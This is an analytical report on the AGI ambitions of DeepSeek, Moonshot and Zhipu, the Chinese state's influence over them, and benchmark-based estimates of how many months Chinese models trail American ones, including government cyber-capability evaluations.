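"We're going to do AGI," Liang told the business outlet Anyong Waves in May 2023, in an interview translated as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). He thought language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking might itself be a language process. If so, human-like AGI could emerge from a language model, and he wanted to test that guess. He made no commercial case for the work, saying that basic research earns little and that the venture capitalists he had approached wanted products and a quick exit.

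The same outlet asked Liang in July 2024 how long AGI would take. "It could be two, five, or ten years," he answered, adding that it would come within his generation's lifetime. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. Liang said even his staff had no agreed roadmap, but DeepSeek had bet on three things: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go because a computer can check the answers, so a model can teach itself.

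Liang's fullest account comes from a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026. A Chinese transcript leaked in July, and the copy on the financial site Gelonghui carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Some passages are garbled. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the transcript as genuine and says the leak reportedly made Liang so angry that he paused a funding round. The views in it also fit his earlier interviews, so it is probably reliable on his general thinking but less so on specific figures.

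According to the transcript, Liang thinks current models already beat people at any problem that comes with a clear description and all the relevant context, but still cannot replace an employee, because nobody can write all that context down. After spending two months getting to know the company, a new employee can follow the instruction "fetch Xiao Wang", while a model has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what he does and where to find him. Liang thinks models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job after training has ended.

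Liang described the route to AGI as a series of steps, each building on the last. Language models came first, followed by chain of thought, the written-out reasoning used by R1, and then, in 2026, by agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Continual learning is next, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. Robots aside, he said he hopes AGI can build DeepSeek's next model. He expects this to happen gradually but at a growing pace, since AI can speed up AI research. In the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he says the first goal of a DeepSeek model is to be useful to DeepSeek.

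Asked how long AGI would take, he gave no date this time. He said that within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, Chinese models might match foreign ones at what current methods can do, but that this would not be AGI. He also admitted that nobody in the world had found a way to do continual learning that really worked.

### Yang Zhilin

Yang has always wanted a popular product as well as AGI. In February 2024 he told the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn that AGI and products were both goals in themselves, and that a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. He hoped to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's business sense, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translation of the interview.

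Yang divided the technology of AGI into three layers. The bottom layer is training ever larger models to predict the next piece of text, which every lab does. The middle layer holds two unsolved problems: how to represent everything, from a film to the contents of a hard drive, in a single form that a model can process, and how to deal with the limited supply of human data. Yang compared AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation would have to work with the data cable unplugged, by learning from material it produces itself. Solving these problems would make possible the top layer, which includes planning, agents and very long context.

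Long context mattered most to him. He thought a model able to take in a billion tokens at once would no longer have the problems models had in 2024 and could adapt to its user without retraining.

Yang gave milestones instead of a date for AGI. He thought that in 2025 or 2026 models might start doing most of their computation on data they had generated, and that models from the "GPT-6" generation onward should be able to improve themselves. He thought a complete AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the business would have to earn along the way.

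By January 2026 he was arguing that models would differ in "taste" because people disagree about what good intelligence is. He said this at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Zhipu held with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that he also quoted an exchange with his own chatbot about why people should keep developing AGI despite the risks. The reason given was that stopping would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

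### Tang Jie and Zhang Peng

Zhipu's two leading figures are Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who is its founder and chief scientist, and Zhang Peng, its chief executive. Tang spoke at AGI-Next two days after the company's shares began trading. He models the route to AGI on how a person develops. A child first memorises, then learns to reason, and language models have done the same. Tang listed what they still lack:

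- the ability to combine sight, sound and touch into one perception, as the brain does
- lasting memory and continual learning
- reflection and self-awareness, including the ability to explain their own behaviour

Tang thinks AI might one day be conscious, though he noted that experts from the labs disagree about self-awareness. His practical test is closer to Liang's. He said that once a model can complete long tasks on a phone or computer, it will have taken up an occupation, and only then can it move into the physical world. He gave no year for AGI. He warned the audience against believing that China had overtaken America, since the best American models are closed and "our gap might still be widening".

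Zhang is more cautious about timing. In September 2025 he told reporters that by 2030 AI might surpass people in one or a few respects but would probably fall short of them in most. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he described the history of AI as a series of waves and said nothing develops "in a perfectly upward curve forever".

In its listing prospectus, published in December 2025, Zhipu also presents itself as pursuing AGI. Companies are legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, but an investor could not easily prove a stated ambition false. The accounts in the prospectus are more informative, showing that Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue of 312 million. On the day of the listing, Tang told staff in a letter that Zhipu would return fully to research on foundation models, the large general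 models on which products are built.

### Whether the labs act as they talk

Talk of AGI helps a company recruit and raise money, so the founders' conduct is better evidence of their aims than their speeches. DeepSeek's early conduct matched what Liang said. It ran no advertising campaign to keep the users who arrived with R1, hired mostly recent graduates, and published its methods along with its models. One of those methods redesigned the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate distant parts of a text, and cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. It began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent months making it work. In the 2026 transcript, Liang says assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time.

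Such research would also suit a company that only wanted to sell cheap AI, since a design that saves memory lowers the cost of every answer. Work on continual learning is a better test of a company's aims because it has no product yet. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said at AGI-Next that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable, and that few know how to approach continual learning. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's staff spend time on it, but that it needs ideas more than chips or full-time staff, and he called it a lucky dip. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a company that treats the problem this way from one that has put it off.

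Several of Liang's other statements no longer describe DeepSeek. In 2024 he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term, but by October 2026 the company had raised more than 150 billion yuan. In May 2026 he told investors that doubling the price of the API would almost double DeepSeek's income, because customers would hardly use it less, but that the company chose not to. It aimed only to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. In August, however, it raised V4-Pro's price sharply, most of all for busy hours, which suggests that it was short of chips.

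TechNode summed up the May meeting in its headline, *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026). Liang had said it would be too early to concentrate on products for as far ahead as he could see. Five months later DeepSeek set up a product department that combines the app, the website, the developer platform and Harness, a program that lets DeepSeek's models work as agents and that outsiders can extend with plug-ins. The department's head is Cui Tianyi, who worked for almost nine years at the trading firm Jane Street and joined DeepSeek in March. According to *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026), Harness had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 plug-ins by 4 November. 李 expects product work and basic research to compete for the same engineers. The department is less of a reversal than it looks, because Liang had also told the investors that a coding agent was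 the most important thing to build at this stage.

The robotics investments depart further from Liang's plan, which was to leave robots until last so that self-improving models could do the tedious work of developing them. In August 2026 DeepSeek bought about 141 million yuan of shares in the stock market listing of the robot maker Unitree, agreed to hold them for three years and signed a memorandum on joint research. In October Chinese media reported that DeepSeek also planned to invest in two start-ups that develop AI for robots. TMTPost (钛媒体) connects these deals with a DeepSeek job advertisement saying that AGI will not stop at text and that models must understand the physical world. The Unitree stake is small compared with the 11 billion yuan that DeepSeek spent on computing in the first seven months of the year, and it leaves others to build the robots. It looks like preparation for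 the last step of Liang's plan, and does not show that DeepSeek has changed the order of the steps.

Moonshot has had difficulty pursuing AGI and a mass-market product at once. 李 reports that in late 2024 it spent more than 100 million yuan on advertising in a single month, and that many of the new users left once they had collected their reward points. Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher, said in February 2025 that the team had seen the promise of long chains of thought early on. It prioritized long context because the extra reasoning would be slow and expensive to run, and so delayed its work on what turned out to be the next big advance in capability until after OpenAI released o1.

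R1's success without advertising led Moonshot to rethink. In an internal letter at the end of 2025, Yang said Moonshot's products would focus on agents in 2026 and that the company would stop chasing user numbers. Moonshot still chooses a selling point for each model, and for K3.1 Pro it chose 3D design, which Liang considers irrelevant to AGI. After the launch, some developers complained that the more complicated examples relied on other companies' 3D models. On 29 October, Moonshot published a guide explaining how K3.1 Pro works with such tools.

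Of the three, DeepSeek has made the clearest commercial sacrifices for research, at least until the summer of 2026. Zhipu and Moonshot also spend heavily on research, which is consistent with a sincere wish to build AGI but does not prove it, since any company that hoped to dominate a large new market would do the same.

### What the government's plans say

The government's main policy on AI is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 26 August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets targets for how widely AI is used. More than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy and society should use new devices, agents and other applications of AI by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have become an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The plan does not mention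 AGI, but it calls for work on basic theory and new model designs, and for support of several technical approaches at once, so it could cover research by a lab pursuing AGI.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, takes the same approach. The Communist Party's leadership adopted the recommendations for it in October 2025, and the national legislature approved the plan in March 2026. Under the recommendations, officials are to carry out AI Plus in full, seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, and pursue breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology. Xi Jinping had set the same priorities in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, that China should rely on itself in AI and direct its development towards applications.

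Officials sometimes use the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Politburo said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing it, and a month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI, a system with many uses, such as an ordinary chatbot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it that way in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, its summary of an interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu. The term's use in an official document therefore does not show that the government wants a machine that can do most of what people do.

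Zhu heads a state-backed institute in Beijing whose name contains the same term, and he thinks China should not copy America's focus on large language models. He would rather explore several approaches at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from little data. If the state is backing AGI in the strong sense, some of the money may be going to institutes like his, which a study of the three labs would not cover.

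### How the state can steer the labs

Beijing can influence a company without owning it. Officials decide which firms may list their shares, and in November 2020 they stopped the listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. All three labs have share listings planned or in prospect, and even a listing in Hong Kong requires clearance from mainland regulators. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given how much power the Party has over a small lab.

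**Investment.** State bodies invested about 28 billion yuan in DeepSeek's October funding round, months after Liang's remark about the single cent. City governments have backed Zhipu for longer. In March 2025 alone, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in it. Moonshot's best-known investors, Alibaba and Tencent, are private companies.

Of the three labs, Zhipu depends most on public-sector customers, and ChinaTalk describes it as focused on serving the state. Many government offices installed DeepSeek's models after R1 came out, but this gave them little influence over the company. The weights are free, so DeepSeek earns nothing when an office runs them on its own computers.

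Chinese regulators have pressed large technology companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, which makes Huawei's limited output more valuable. Liang said in May 2026 that Huawei had set aside about 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips for DeepSeek, while large internet companies might be getting more than 100,000. He wanted the chips mainly to help Huawei build up its software, which he called something like a historic mission. It is unclear from the transcript whether officials had any part in allocating the chips.

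In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. The stated worry was that they might give away secrets. Neither report named Moonshot or Zhipu.

Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or similar service have had to file it with China's internet regulator after a security assessment. The first group of companies, including Zhipu, got approval that month. Officials can use this process to delay a product, but the rules exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so they would not stop a lab from training a much more powerful model in private.

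The American government alleges a closer relationship in Zhipu's case. When it put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, it said Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. It published no supporting details, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

These ties give the state ways to stop or delay the labs and, in Zhipu's case, considerable influence over what the company sells. None of them is evidence that an official has told a lab to build AGI or not to build it.

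### Exceptions, or an unannounced policy

One reading is that the three labs are exceptions, with founders who want AGI, while the government wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI and supports the labs because they supply the models. The plans support this reading. So do complaints from the industry about computing power, since a government in a hurry to reach AGI would want Chinese labs to put more of it into research. Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at AGI-Next that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs put a huge share of theirs into next-generation research.

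The other reading is that the state backs AGI without saying so. It would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would strengthen the case in Washington for tighter export controls. After "Made in China 2025", a plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, alarmed the Trump administration in 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it but kept subsidising the same industries. The state also would not need a secret laboratory, because private companies are already doing the work. It has not tried to hide the companies' ambitions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) told foreign audiences in January 2025 that Liang had founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) credits the AGI-Next conference to a Beijing key laboratory at Tsinghua, a public university.

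So far the evidence favours the first reading, mainly because DeepSeek received only a fraction of the Huawei chips that went to companies running shopping and video apps. That would be odd if DeepSeek were the state's chosen route to AGI. But the figures come from an unconfirmed transcript and date from before the state's large investment in October. State funds may also have bought shares because they expected a profit when DeepSeek lists.

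Some future events would be hard to explain as support for deployment alone. The clearest would be an order to pool chips from several companies for one very large training run, particularly if customers then had to wait for service. Another would be a leading lab that stopped publishing its weights and papers at the government's request while its spending on training kept rising. A third would be state investors demanding votes or board seats at DeepSeek and using them to protect long-term research from pressure to earn money. Evidence for the first reading would include state shareholders pushing DeepSeek towards products, new computing centres that mostly serve customers, and officials judging the labs by how many businesses use their models.

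## How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models six weeks to eight months behind the best American models on sale. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Chinese models come closest on rankings of everyday coding and web design, and are furthest behind on long, difficult tasks and on questions their makers have never seen.

### How a gap becomes a number of months

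Testers normally measure the gap in months by taking a Chinese model, finding an earlier American model that performed equally well, and counting the time between the two releases. The time a Chinese lab will need to match today's best American model is a different figure, and it can only be forecast. The two figures agree only if both countries improve at the same steady rate.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models almost never have exactly the same score, so there are several ways to measure how far a Chinese model is behind. A tester can count the months from the American model that scored just above it or just below it, or draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. On an index run by the research group Epoch AI, Kimi K3's estimated lag ranged from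 4.4 to 6.1 months, depending only on the method used.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, uses item response theory, a method first developed for exams taken by people. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals the difficulty of a task (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then finds the values of θ and δ that best predict those results. Because this method estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can compare models that took different sets of tests.

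The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δ, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 a score of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), V4 solves it about 22% of the time (odds of about 0.28 to 1). Each score has a margin of error of ±28 points, so the true ratio of their odds is probably between 11 and 18.

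CAISI estimates the gap in time by finding an American model with a similar score. For V4 this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a straight line for each country through the models that were more capable than every earlier model from that country.

The method uses one number to describe a model's ability. This is a simplification because a model may build excellent web pages but be poor at hacking, so CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber skills.

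### What the government testers found

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls that its results bear on. But CAISI publishes the scores for each test, so outsiders can check how it reached its conclusions.

In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the hacking problems in Cybench, while Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, solved 47% and GPT-5 solved 74%. It scored higher than both on a test of high-school competition mathematics.

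The V4 evaluation followed in May 2026 and estimated the gap at eight months. In July, CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind. In cyber skills it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of four months.

The drop from eight months to six may be partly due to a change of tests. The V4 evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, but the GLM-5.2 evaluation did not. The two Chinese models were nearly tied on several tests that both took. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified and V4 scored 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and V4 scored 90%. GLM-5.2 was clearly stronger than V4 only at hacking.

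The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a week after its launch. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it scores points for each stage it reaches.

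K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it for 20 on average.

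The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so these figures overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company.

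K3's deficit on ExploitBench looks smaller when it is compared with American models that were only a few months old. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI reported 41% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. The two sets of runs are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. But most of the gap between 32% and 76% seems to come from a large improvement in the newest American models. CAISI and UK AISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

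UK AISI had separately measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and V4 matched one released five months earlier.

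Both models did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier when it was new. UK AISI gives its simulated attacks less weight because it has few of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

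Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the difference between short and long tasks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than they first appear. He also wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that K3 showed signs of tuning to popular benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the results on The Last Ones fit his interpretation.

### Rankings that put the Chinese labs closer

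The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis combines scores on several benchmarks into one number out of 100. On 30 April 2026, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Kimi K2.6 at 54 and V4 at 52, against 60 for GPT-5.5. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 60, so the American lead over the best open-weight model had shrunk from six points to three in under three months.

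These scores imply the smallest time gaps of any major index. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the software developer yaroslavvb, used the same index to estimate that V4 was 2.2 months behind, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. These estimates fit Fedasiuk's claim that the gap had shrunk to weeks.

Agent tasks and fairly short programming problems make up 58% of the index. scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well but general ability badly, because it uses hand-picked weights and doesn't adjust for how hard each test is.

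Arena, which runs the web-page ranking that K3 led in July, also ranks models by users' votes on their text answers. K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking and ranked above the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Votes are good evidence of what people like on ordinary requests, but weaker evidence about difficult work, because a voter may not notice a subtle mistake.

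Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used Arena ratings for its best-known comparison of the two countries. It found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026. These percentages have little meaning, because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. At ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

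News reports often give the gap as a percentage too. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. The percentage gap will also shrink by itself as models from both countries approach full marks.

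Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory, as CAISI does, but with different benchmarks. It also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones for the first five months of 2026, with an average difference of 8 points on the index. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

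Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is smaller than CAISI's because of how Epoch counts. For each day, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not *significantly* better. An open-weight model that is probably a little worse, but within the margin of error, therefore counts as having caught up. A stricter rule applied to the same scores would give a gap close to CAISI's.

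K3 was too new for Epoch's analysis, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score from the benchmarks available in July. The score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The newsletter Interconnects judged that K3 had cut a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

The table shows how much a single model's estimated lag depends on the test. Figures are in months behind the matching American model.

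| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | 6 | – |
| CAISI, hacking only | – | 4 | – |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | – |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 | just under 7 | – |
| Epoch AI's index, as calculated by scaling01 | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis' index, as converted by yaroslavvb and scaling01 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

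### Why harder tests show a larger gap

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, which hides differences in their ability. Under the formula CAISI uses, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times V4's on every task. If GPT-5.5 succeeds on a hard task 80% of the time, V4 succeeds 22% of the time. But if a question is so easy that GPT-5.5 answers it correctly 99.9% of the time, V4 still gets it right 98.6% of the time. With a gap that small, a few ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can decide the ranking.

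CAISI's results for V4 follow this pattern. On three sets of school competition mathematics, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a collection of difficult hacking puzzles, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

Testers keep having to replace benchmarks because models improve until the scores no longer separate them. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models from 2023 on the standard tests of the time, which used multiple-choice questions, word problems and short programming tasks. On its combined scale, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Today's leading models would all do well on those tests, so any account of how the gap has changed depends partly on when testers switched to harder ones.

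Artificial Analysis has also revised its index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations. By early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 46 or 47 and trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3, a weaker model, had scored 57 in July and trailed by three, so the scale must have changed. The wider gap does not show that Moonshot fell further behind, because it could come from the new tests, from the American models released in between, or from both.

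Held-out benchmarks tend to show a wider gap for a different reason, which is that labs cannot train on their unpublished questions and have less opportunity to practise on similar ones. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are both held out, although a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI found that V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. DeepSeek's own paper put the model three to six months behind, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, which says the gap felt larger.

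K3 also did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In early results from Epoch AI, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

A poor score on a held-out test does not prove that a lab tuned its model to public tests, because the lab may have had other priorities. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them for agents or image understanding and none for hacking, so it may have put little effort into training K3 to attack software. The Decoder also raised the possibility that K3's hacking results were weak because it learned partly by distillation from American models.

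### The dispute over CAISI's method

The most detailed criticism of the eight-month estimate came two weeks after CAISI published it, from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the Interconnects newsletter. They argued that three of the nine tests V4 took accounted for most of its low score, and that each had a problem:

- **The hacking puzzles.** CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and estimated the rest of its score statistically.
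- **PortBench.** CAISI wrote this test itself and keeps it private, so nobody outside can inspect it.
- **ARC-AGI-2.** CAISI scored it differently from the public leaderboard.

CAISI's own table supports them on how much these tests matter. On the other six, V4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on four and lower on two. Opus 4.6 was less than three months old when DeepSeek released V4, so a tester who used only those six might have put the gap at under three months instead of eight. The weighting adds to the effect because CAISI weights each subject equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test V4 took, counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

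Brand and Lambert also objected that CAISI tests every model on programming tasks with the same simple tool for typing commands and a fixed allowance of text. Developers normally use a more elaborate program that manages files and long tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and labs train their models to work inside such programs. Brand and Lambert gave an example of what the simple setup misses. Benchmarks suggest that AI cannot yet move a large application to another programming language, but the software project Bun had just done this with changes to a million lines of code. They wanted testers to run each model with the tools and instructions that suit it best.

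CAISI's documents answer part of this. CAISI chose its tests before seeing V4's results, so it did not pick the ones that made the model look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 applied to all the models, so it affects comparisons with the public leaderboard more than the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 two months later, it used wording that Zhipu supplied for the mathematics questions. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that wording.

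The estimated score on the hacking puzzles and the reliance on so few tests remain weaknesses. But two of the three disputed tests are the held-out ones, and without them V4 would be judged only on material its developers could have trained for. V4's low scores on them are a reason to collect more tests of the same kind.

It is also unclear which country's models would gain more from better tools. A simple setup handicaps American models as well, and Anthropic trains Claude to work in Claude Code. The two critics disagree about the size of the gap. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, thinks the open models are closer to the frontier than the tests suggest. Nathan Lambert also finds the tests imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead.

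Comparisons of single attempts also leave out price. UK AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at The Last Ones, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 at the companies' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. AISI also said that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best performance out of them.

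The evidence best supports a gap of four to seven months for models released in mid-2026. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, UK AISI's hacking tests and Epoch AI's index all fall in that range, although the three use different tests. The eight-month figure for V4 may be somewhat too high. The figures of under two months for K3 come from an index weighted mostly toward the kinds of work Chinese models do best.

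### American models that are not on sale

All these estimates count from a model's release date, but a lab can use a model long before releasing it. In the clearest example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company gave a limited group of outsiders access on 7 April. American labs therefore reach each level of ability before the release dates used in these estimates.

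Chinese labs also wait before releasing finished models, and if both sides waited equally long, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 thinks the American labs wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests adding about a month to the gap. There is little public evidence about how long DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu hold finished models before release, so the one-month figure is a guess.

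Unreleased models also affect how far ahead the leaders are. On Epoch AI's scale, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at about 161 and K3 at 155.5. Including Mythos Preview lengthens the forward-looking gap but does not change K3's backward-looking gap, because American labs had passed K3's level before Mythos Preview existed. Based on each lab's own trend, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Zhipu to match Mythos Preview in the last days of December 2026, almost nine months after its launch. The trend for China as a whole pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the launch.

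scaling01 suspected that K3 had seemed to catch up in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, including GPT-6, while they waited for clearer rules on releasing models with dangerous skills. OpenAI did have GPT-6 Astra on the market by late October. That fits the suspicion but does not show how long the model had been ready.

Whether to count unreleased models depends on what the estimate is for. A business choosing a supplier can buy only what is on sale. But a lab that uses AI to speed up its own research works with its best internal model, so the gap between internal models matters more for Amodei's argument about a lasting American lead. Estimates based on released models probably understate that gap.

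### Estimates since August 2026

The most important new evidence is UK AISI's December report that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. In July, AISI had warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

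Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, so the gap was about four months. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen considerably. So Moonshot kept pace with fast American progress over that period, at least in hacking.

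EconoTimes reported a lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro, based on the Progress Index, a measure launched in late October. The article does not name the American model that K3.1 Pro matched or explain how the index works, so the figure adds little to UK AISI's. Both estimates compare K3.1 Pro with American models released before it. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The time a Chinese lab takes to match those models will show whether the gap has stayed the same.

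Some researchers think the number of months is the wrong thing to measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) asked what would happen to the gap if American companies agreed to slow down for safety. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. A Chinese lab four months behind could soon overtake a paused American one if most of its ability were home-grown, but it would slow down too if it relied mainly on copying American models.

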